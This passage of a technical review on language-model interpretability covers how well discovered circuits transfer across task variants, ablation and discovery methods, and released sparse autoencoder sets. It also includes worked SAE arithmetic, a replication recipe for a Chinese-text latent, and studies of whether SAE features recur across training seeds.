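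### Changing the version of the task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. The tasks were the indirect-object task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads what is in each box and then names the contents of one box.

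They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then measured that circuit's faithfulness on another variant of the same task. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit scored below the second variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise in the test sets. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
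|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but most of the pairs came from entity binding, so this fraction is weak evidence about tasks in general. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap also fell as the positions got farther apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

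A faithful circuit may also combine more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama with an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and these scores would not have revealed the mixture. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit from entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

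To separate such mixtures, they suggest grouping examples by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. The groups largely separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits didn't consistently divide the examples better than circuits from random groups.

### Components, edges and ablation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the words in the prompt were. The prompt in their copying task contains five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth. They used four sets of words, from rarer to more common, and a control set sampled by frequency. They drew three fresh samples for each set and tested five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

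These circuits are lists of edges, but most circuit studies test whole components. A component-level test keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected edge, so many unselected edges stay active. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 when only the edges common to all five word sets were active. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 0.85, to about 0.97. Two teams using different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same set of edges is enough to perform the task.

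The type of ablation matters too. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from a paired corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that standard circuit scores are fragile. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary of that work, faithfulness depends on the ablation method, and a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

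In their own experiments on Pythia-410M, they started with the edges common to all five word sets, then added the edges found for only one set. These edges raised accuracy by 0.45 under resample ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation, but only 0.001 under zero ablation. Zero ablation had pushed the larger models' accuracy close to chance, so there was little effect to measure.

Some conclusions depend less on the ablation method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from otherwise intact models and measured the loss of accuracy. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. That may be because removing a small circuit leaves most of the model unchanged, whereas a faithfulness test disables nearly everything outside the circuit.

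### Switching the discovery algorithm

Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output stays close enough to the full model's without it. EAP-IG instead ranks all edges by estimated importance. On the same copying data, the two algorithms' circuits overlapped by 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.28 in the largest.

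They also performed very differently. With the same number of edges as ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, probably because ranking edges separately can select ones that don't connect. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy.

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the algorithm altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

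Even the same algorithm can find different circuits in different samples of similar prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges that ACDC found for a given word set appeared in all three samples. Redundancy is a likely explanation. If either of two edges can carry the information a later head needs, ACDC can remove one without harm but must then keep the other. A small difference in the data can change which one it removes.

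### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that many different circuits can express one mechanism. Their main evidence is that the circuits work on each other's data. On average, a Pythia-1.4B circuit had an accuracy of 0.88 on its own word set and 0.86 on the others. Edges selected for only one set kept 81–97% of their benefit on the others, depending on the model.

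They also swapped activations at the end of the prompt between examples with words of different frequency. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other example's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps between examples from the same word set worked almost equally well. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with 94–99% of the benefit transferring.

To check that their test could detect a difference, the researchers built a case with a known one. They trained ten small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a token from earlier in the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. Circuits found for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while the edges specific to one rule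 gave no benefit on the other.

The table compares edge overlap with transfer. The figures for task variants are medians from Rai and colleagues, and the others are averages from Bayat Makou and colleagues.

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Did they transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, fresh sample of similar words | 0.39 | Yes |
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, words of different frequency | 0.37 | Mostly |
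| Control models, same rule | 0.79 | Yes |
| Control models, different rules | 0.21 | No |
| Task variants | 0.54 | Both ways |
| Task variants | 0.55 | One way |
| Task variants | 0.45 | Neither way |

Overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits perform the same function. Circuits for copying mostly worked on each other's data with an overlap of 0.37, while circuits for task variants did not, despite a higher median overlap of 0.45. The models and algorithms differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But even among the task variants, overlap couldn't distinguish circuit pairs that transferred in one direction from pairs that transferred in both.

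When only word frequency changes, the transfer results favour one mechanism with several possible circuits. The seven pairs of task variants where transfer failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, although they are only 5% of all pairs.

The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or that the two may partly overlap. But one-way failures also occurred in the copying experiment. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That explanation doesn't apply directly to the task variants, where each circuit kept the same 5% of edges, but it shows that a one-way failure needn't mean a different mechanism.

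The evidence for a single copying mechanism isn't conclusive either. Edges specific to one word set helped slightly more on that set than on the others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resample ablation, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation. However, the larger models barely worked under zero ablation. In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation was 0.05 to 0.07 by their published averages, which is larger than under resample ablation but less certain. Slight specialisation remains possible, and they did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

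With either name order, GPT-2 small uses head 9.9 to copy the name that occurs once, but the cues it uses to recognise that name depend on the order. This counts as one mechanism if we describe it as "copy the remaining name", but as two if we include how the model finds the name. A claim about another model needs to specify which level of description it uses.

### A baseline from unrelated tasks

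High overlap between circuits can be as misleading as low overlap. Li and Subramani distinguish two properties that a task's circuit should have: consistency, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specificity, meaning that the circuit differs from those for unrelated tasks.

They tested both on addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. The five models had about 2 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each example, they selected the most important 10% of parts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and again with individual MLP neurons.

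In the table, consistency is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy on a task drops when researchers remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's.

| Parts | Algorithm | Consistency | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
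| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific, and neuron circuits had the opposite problem. In Gemma-2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried SAE latents, the latents were about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent.

Much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks comes from the MLPs. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of these components has about 24, and nearly all of them are MLPs whatever the task. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the other three was a head that attends mainly to the start of the text.

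This makes chance the wrong baseline. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of a model's parts would have an expected overlap of about 0.05, but the EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore far above chance but below the average for different tasks. The shared parts may well be important for all these tasks, in which case finding them in two models would reveal a real similarity. But it wouldn't be evidence that the models solve a particular task in the same way.

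A comparison between models needs the same kind of baseline. After matching up the parts of the two models, the researcher should compare model A's indirect-object circuit with model B's, and also with model B's circuits for unrelated tasks. If the first overlap were 0.60 and the others averaged 0.57, only the difference of 0.03 could be evidence that the models share something specific to the task.

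Merullo and colleagues had a baseline of this kind within one model. Li and Subramani object that the large overlap between the indirect-object and colour tasks could come from components that every task uses. The much smaller overlap with the year-completion task makes that less likely. The colour comparison also counted only attention heads, so it left out the MLPs that dominate the overlap in Li and Subramani's results.

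Repeating the analysis on the first model with fresh prompts gives a rough upper limit on the overlap to expect between two models' circuits. For the copying task in Pythia-1.4B, that limit was an edge overlap of 0.39. If a second model's circuit, after matching, had an overlap of 0.35 with the first model's, the two would be nearly as similar as circuits from repeated analyses of the first model.

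## Released sparse autoencoder sets and what they make possible

Researchers can also compare models by their SAE latents instead of their circuits. Several groups have published SAEs for whole families of models, so someone who finds a latent for Chinese text in one model can look for its counterpart in another without training anything.

### The arithmetic of an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of latent strengths, f(x). The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation, x̂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two parts as:

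f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's are tables of learned weights and the b's are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. An SAE has far more latents than the activation has numbers. For example, the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers, and its released SAEs have about 65,000 latents. The function σ sets most strengths to zero, so only a few directions contribute to any one activation.

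Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ, which turns negative numbers into zero, and a penalty on the total strength of the latents. The penalty affects both which latents are active and how strong they are. Two newer rules, TopK and JumpReLU, better separate these effects. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves strengths above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. A TopK SAE therefore uses the same number of latents for every token, while a JumpReLU SAE can use more for some tokens than for others.

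For a JumpReLU SAE, training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents, known as L0, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty for each one. TopK doesn't need the second term because K already fixes the number of active latents.

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers, x = (2, 4), and an SAE has three latents with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all the constants are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 2 for A, 4 for B and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for C.

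With TopK and K = 1, only C stays active. The reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), and the squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. With JumpReLU and thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, A and B stay active but C doesn't. The reconstruction is then exactly (2, 4). If λ is 1, the one-latent description has a loss of 1.64 and the two-latent description has a loss of 2, so training favours the first. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 1.14 and 1, so training favours the second.

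For the same model activation, a researcher with one SAE would report a single feature, C, and a researcher with the other would report A and B. Two teams studying different models can therefore disagree simply because their SAEs split activations into features differently.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a different sparsity term, λ × (2/L*) × (L0 − L*)², where L* is a target number of active latents. This makes it easier to train SAEs of similar sparsity on different models, because the effect of a given λ in the older formula depends on the activations.

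Transcoders use the same kind of encoder and decoder as sparse autoencoders, but they predict an MLP layer's output from its input. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers become linear, which makes circuits much easier to trace. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, so the latents only need to describe the part of the output that this map doesn't capture.

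### Measuring how good an SAE is

The published sets usually come with three numbers, including the average L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. In the example, if the average activation were (0, 0), guessing it would give an error of 2² + 4² = 20, so C alone would leave 0.64/20, or 3.2%, unexplained.

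The third measure tests whether the model can use the reconstructions in place of the original activations. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one point in the model with the SAE's reconstructions, and measures how much the next-token prediction loss increases. Lieberum and colleagues call this increase the delta loss. Some researchers convert it into "loss recovered", the share of the increase in loss from ablating the activations that the reconstructions avoid. Suppose the model's loss is 2.40 normally, 2.50 with the reconstructions, and 6.40 with the activations ablated. The delta loss is 0.10, and the loss recovered is (6.40 − 2.50)/(6.40 − 2.40), or 97.5%.

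The percentage depends heavily on how much damage the ablation does. If ablating a single MLP's output raised the loss only to 2.60, the same delta loss of 0.10 would mean the SAE recovered just 50%. Delta loss isn't comparable between places in the model either. In both Gemma Scope sets, it was consistently higher for the residual stream than for MLP and attention outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly similar. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because every later layer reads the residual stream, so small errors there do more harm.

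These measures don't show whether the latents are understandable. To estimate that, McDougall and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of a latent from example texts, then use the explanation to pick out other texts on which the latent was active. Latents that were active less often tended to score higher. Both Gemma Scope papers warn that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

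### What the released sets contain

Gemma Scope first let researchers outside large companies use SAEs to study nearly every part of a modern model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. To build it, Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

The second set, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3 in both base and chat versions. Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, plus transcoders. The layers 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model have a wider choice of sizes and sparsity levels, and one combination of size and sparsity comes in several random seeds. The set also includes crosscoders, which learn one shared list of latents for those four layers. Cross-layer transcoders, which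 predict the outputs of many MLPs at once, are available only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

Other developers have released SAEs for Llama and Qwen models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for one Llama model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) covers a much larger model, but only at one layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added seven Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the chat versions of three.

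| Set | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, mostly base | Every layer of the 2B and 9B, three layers of the 27B; 16,000 to 1 million latents |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Every layer; 16,000 to 1 million latents; L0 of about 10 to 150 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Every layer and sublayer; 32,000 or 128,000 latents |
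| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 of the 8B (L0 of 91) and layer 50 of the 70B (L0 of 121) |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from 1.7B to 35B, all base except the 27B | Residual stream at every layer; 32,000 to 128,000 latents; L0 of 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Three places in each layer of the 1.7B and 4B |

Researchers can also download transcoders for several model families. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used public sets for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen3, as well as cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

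The better choice between SAEs and transcoders may depend on the model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), work from 2024 found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with a larger advantage in larger models. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite at all six layers they compared in Gemma 2 2B. A team that chooses between them based on results from one model family could easily pick the worse tool for another.

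### Current models without SAEs

Coverage is much thinner for the newest and largest open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 recently added SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, each for a single layer near the middle of its model. The list includes three of the four Gemma 4 sizes, but not 26B A4B. One independent release, *gemma-loupe*, has SAEs for all 35 layers of the small Gemma 4 E2B, though nobody appears to have reviewed it.

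*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten open models or model families from January and February 2026, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, z.AI's GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. In mid-October, Neuronpedia, the main public website for browsing SAEs, had SAEs for only one of the ten, Qwen3.5. It also had none for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3-Flash. It listed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but with no SAE release.

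SAEs for some of these models may exist elsewhere, but the largest model with SAEs on the site was Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. A researcher testing whether a finding holds in the strongest open models will usually have to train an SAE or use a method that doesn't need one.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens, a software library for training and using SAEs, loads many public sets through the same commands. Each developer stores its SAEs in its own format, so without SAELens a researcher comparing two families would have to write loading code for both. The user supplies the name of a release and an SAE identifier that specifies the layer, width and sparsity. The organisation Decode runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*).

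Neuronpedia's page for each latent shows the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes, how often it is active, and usually a label written by a language model. Visitors can type in their own text to see whether a latent responds, or search more than 50 million latents by label. They can also steer some models from the browser and download the underlying data in bulk for larger analyses. Each page has its own link, which researchers can cite.

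The identifiers still need checking. The download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for the Gemma 3 4B chat model describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270M base model. Its sample code also tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues' table, covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model. These errors are probably left over from copying text between pages, but anyone who follows such an example for the wrong model could get plausible but meaningless results. The configuration file stored with each SAE is a better guide.

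### A replication from start to finish

In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a Qwen3 model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one, number 6159, that responds to Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. This single example doesn't show how often the fix works or whether suppressing a different latent would also have helped.

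A replication could test the broader claim that language models have a latent for Chinese text whose activity causes unwanted switches into Chinese. The researcher might begin with Qwen3-8B, continue with Qwen3-1.7B, and then try a Gemma 3 model, and would first check that each model sometimes makes this mistake. If a Gemma model never mixes in Chinese, suppressing the latent can't reduce the problem, though steering can still show whether the latent pushes the model towards Chinese.

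1. **Find candidates.** Collect a few hundred passages in Chinese and their English translations, so that the two groups differ in language but not in subject. Run both through the model, encode the activations at one layer, and average each latent's strength over each group. A latent that averages 6.0 on the Chinese passages and 0.1 on the English ones is a good candidate. The Qwen Team calls this the contrastive method.
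2. **Try to prove the candidates wrong.** Test them on new texts, including Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and English articles about China. A latent that responds to both isn't specific to the Chinese language.
3. **Ablate.** On prompts that often cause the mistake, set the latent to zero and count how many answers still contain Chinese. Do the same with control latents that are about as active.
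4. **Steer.** On ordinary English prompts, increase the latent and see whether the model starts writing Chinese before its answers become incoherent.
5. **Repeat from the beginning on the next model.** Latent 6159 in another SAE will almost certainly have nothing to do with Chinese.

The ablation in step 3 is safest as a small correction to the original activation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the formula for transcoders:

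Δ = W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z holds the original latent strengths and z′ holds the changed ones. The researchers add Δ to the MLP's real output, and the same approach works for an SAE on the residual stream. If the latent for Chinese has a strength of 6 and the researchers set it to zero, Δ is −6 times that latent's direction. Replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction would also introduce reconstruction error, which could change the answer by itself.

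For step 4, the Qwen Team adds a multiple of the latent's direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

The right α varies between models. Lieberum and colleagues found that the typical size of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same α might be far too large for one model and have no effect on another. If activations have an average length of 50 in one model and 2,000 in another, an α of 10 in the first is equivalent to 400 in the second, because each is a fifth of the average.

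Ablation and steering can give different results. A wide SAE may split one broad latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, it might have separate latents for Chinese news, dialogue and technical writing, and suppressing one could have little effect because the others remain active. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit caused the same difficulty. It therefore makes sense to ablate the best few candidates together as well as separately before concluding that a model lacks the feature.

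### Matching the SAEs

The comparison is fair only if the two SAEs are similar enough that a difference in results probably comes from the models. Relative depth is fairly easy to match because Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both cover every layer. But Gemma Scope 2 numbers layers from 0 and the Qwen Team's paper numbers them from 1, so off-by-one errors are easy to make.

Choosing SAE widths for models of different sizes is less straightforward, because the number of latents can either stay the same or grow in proportion to the size of the activations. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for ordinary (dense) models have 16 latents for every number in the activation, which means about 32,000 for Qwen3-1.7B and 64,000 for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* all have 163,840 latents. With proportional widths, if the larger model seems to have more finely divided features,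 either the model or its wider SAE could be responsible. A fixed width avoids that problem but may give the larger model too few latents for what it represents. Trying two widths on each model shows whether the result depends on width.

Sparsity also matters when comparing SAEs, as the worked example shows. Gemma Scope 2's "medium" SAEs, with an L0 (number of active latents) of 30 to 60, are the natural match for Qwen-Scope's SAEs with an L0 of 50, but the match isn't exact because Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU and Qwen-Scope uses TopK. Some sets also vary width and sparsity together. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Qwen-Scope offers either 32,000 latents with an L0 of 50 or 128,000 with an L0 of 100. If those two SAEs give different results, the researcher can't tell whether width or sparsity is the cause.

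The training text is the hardest thing to match. The Qwen Team used its own unpublished pretraining data, and Google DeepMind used text similar to Gemma's training data. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this was because the training text was mostly English. If a study using Gemma Scope found few features for languages other than English, the result might reflect the SAEs more than Gemma. Measuring reconstruction error on the study's own prompts, in both models, would at least reveal the problem.

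Even two sets from the same developer can differ in how they were trained. Between its first set, for Gemma 2, and its second, for Gemma 3, Google DeepMind changed the sparsity penalty and added another penalty that removed latents active on more than 10% of tokens. It also adopted Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of the list of latents work as a smaller SAE. This was meant to keep broad latents active on cases that narrower latents also cover. A difference found between the two models with these sets could come from any of these changes.

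SAEs for different models can't be matched perfectly, so the best control is often a second SAE for the first model. Llama 3.1 8B has SAEs from Fudan University, Goodfire and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. If a latent for Chinese text appears in only one of these, its absence from another model's SAE is only weak evidence that the models differ. Separate experiments measure how often latents recur when only the seed changes.

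Released sparse autoencoders already make it practical to study several model families in one paper. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope to study Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and models that DeepSeek distilled from its own larger model.

### Using a base model's SAE on its chat version

Most older SAEs were trained on base models, which only continue text, while most people use chat versions that developers have trained further to follow instructions. To find out whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat model write 1,024 answers, then used both kinds of SAE to reconstruct its activations.

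The base SAEs did almost as well by delta loss but somewhat worse by unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base SAE that misses the new features would then leave more variance unexplained without hurting predictions much. The result agrees with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues.

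The test slightly favored the base SAEs because the researchers trained the chat SAEs on the same ordinary documents, adding the markers that surround a user's message and the model's reply. SAEs trained on real conversations might have outperformed the base SAEs by more.

A base SAE is therefore a reasonable tool for checking whether a feature found in the base model survives in the chat version. It is much less reliable for showing that the chat model lacks a feature. An SAE trained on the chat model is better for studying refusal or the assistant's persona, which chat training might well have created.

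Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for the base and chat versions of every model. McDougall and colleagues made each chat SAE by starting from the base SAE and training it further on the chat model's own answers. This makes the two easy to compare, because a latent will often keep its number and meaning. But the shared starting point also makes them look alike. If latent 500 responds to legal language in both SAEs, that may be partly because the chat SAE inherited it from the base SAE. Finding the feature in SAEs trained independently on the two models would be stronger evidence that both models represent it in the same way.

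Differences in training can also confound comparisons between model sizes. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B were trained on the chat version, while those for the 2B and 9B models were trained on base versions. A feature that appears only in the 27B model might therefore result from its size or its chat training.

### Why DeepMind released a second set

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was no longer putting much effort into SAE research when it published Gemma Scope 2. It had given basic research on such tools less priority after negative results in 2025 on using SAEs for practical tasks. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges this and says the team hopes other researchers will still find the set useful. McDougall and colleagues add that good outside research with the first set had encouraged them. They are more interested in using SAEs to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour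 than in designing new kinds of SAE.

Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines. A Stanford group has already made one such comparison, for steering, in *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

These doubts matter less for replication than for building a product. An SAE can suggest a feature that nobody thought to look for, even if a simpler method would detect or control the behaviour better. But a replication should include a simpler method too. The passages from step 1 are enough for one, which steers with the average activation on the Chinese passages minus the average on the English passages.

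This takes very little computing power and works on any open model, including those without SAEs. If the simple direction makes both models write Chinese but the SAE latent works only in the first, the second model evidently has a usable direction for Chinese, and the more likely explanation is that its SAE failed to isolate it. If neither works in the second model, that is stronger evidence that the original finding doesn't carry over.

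## Whether sparse autoencoder features recur across training runs and models

When a latent from one model's SAE has no counterpart in another model's SAE, the second model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have failed to learn it. To tell these apart, researchers need to know both whether two SAEs trained on the same model learn the same latents and whether the two models have the same features.

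### Matching latents within one model

The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to match them by what they represent. For two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the earlier example of an SAE with three latents, A pointed along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.6, 0.8), so C has a similarity of 0.6 with A and 0.8 with B. Studies often count 0.7 or more as a match, so C would match B but not A. Two random directions can easily match by chance in two dimensions, but in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations they almost never have a similarity above 0.2.

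The next step is to decide who pairs with whom. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent in the first SAE its most similar latent in the second, even if another latent already has that partner. One-to-one matching uses every latent once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these similarities:

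| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. At a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents in the first SAE count as shared. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. The best total is 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.60, from pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Pairing A2 with B1 instead gives at most 0.20 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 1.45. Only A1 now passes the threshold, so one of the three latents counts as shared.

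The result of nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which SAE the matching starts from. When each latent in the second SAE is matched to its nearest neighbour in the first, only B1 has a match above 0.7, so the share drops from two thirds to one third. Nearest-neighbour matching is suited to checking whether the other SAE has anything like a given latent, while one-to-one matching is suited to checking whether the two SAEs contain the same list of latents.

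The two methods give different results when one SAE has several latents close to a single latent in the other. This can result from feature splitting or from near-duplicate latents within an SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found near-duplicates mainly among the latents that account for most of the activation. In seed comparisons, however, the choice of method has made little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found almost the same share of matched latents with either method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard overlap of 0.98.

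### What a new seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the seed for its starting weights. They then matched latents one-to-one between SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

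Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents recurred under a new seed. Overlap in Pythia also fell as the SAEs got wider, so the lower Llama figure doesn't show that larger models have less reproducible features. Overlap was also lower when more latents were active per token, and it rose with longer training.

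Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would probably not have learned that the model represents this kind of citation.

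Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope set started from the same seed. They think this explains why another group was able to match Gemma Scope latents across adjacent layers. Agreement between two released SAEs can therefore come partly from their starting weights. Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs trained from several seeds, so researchers can check for this effect.

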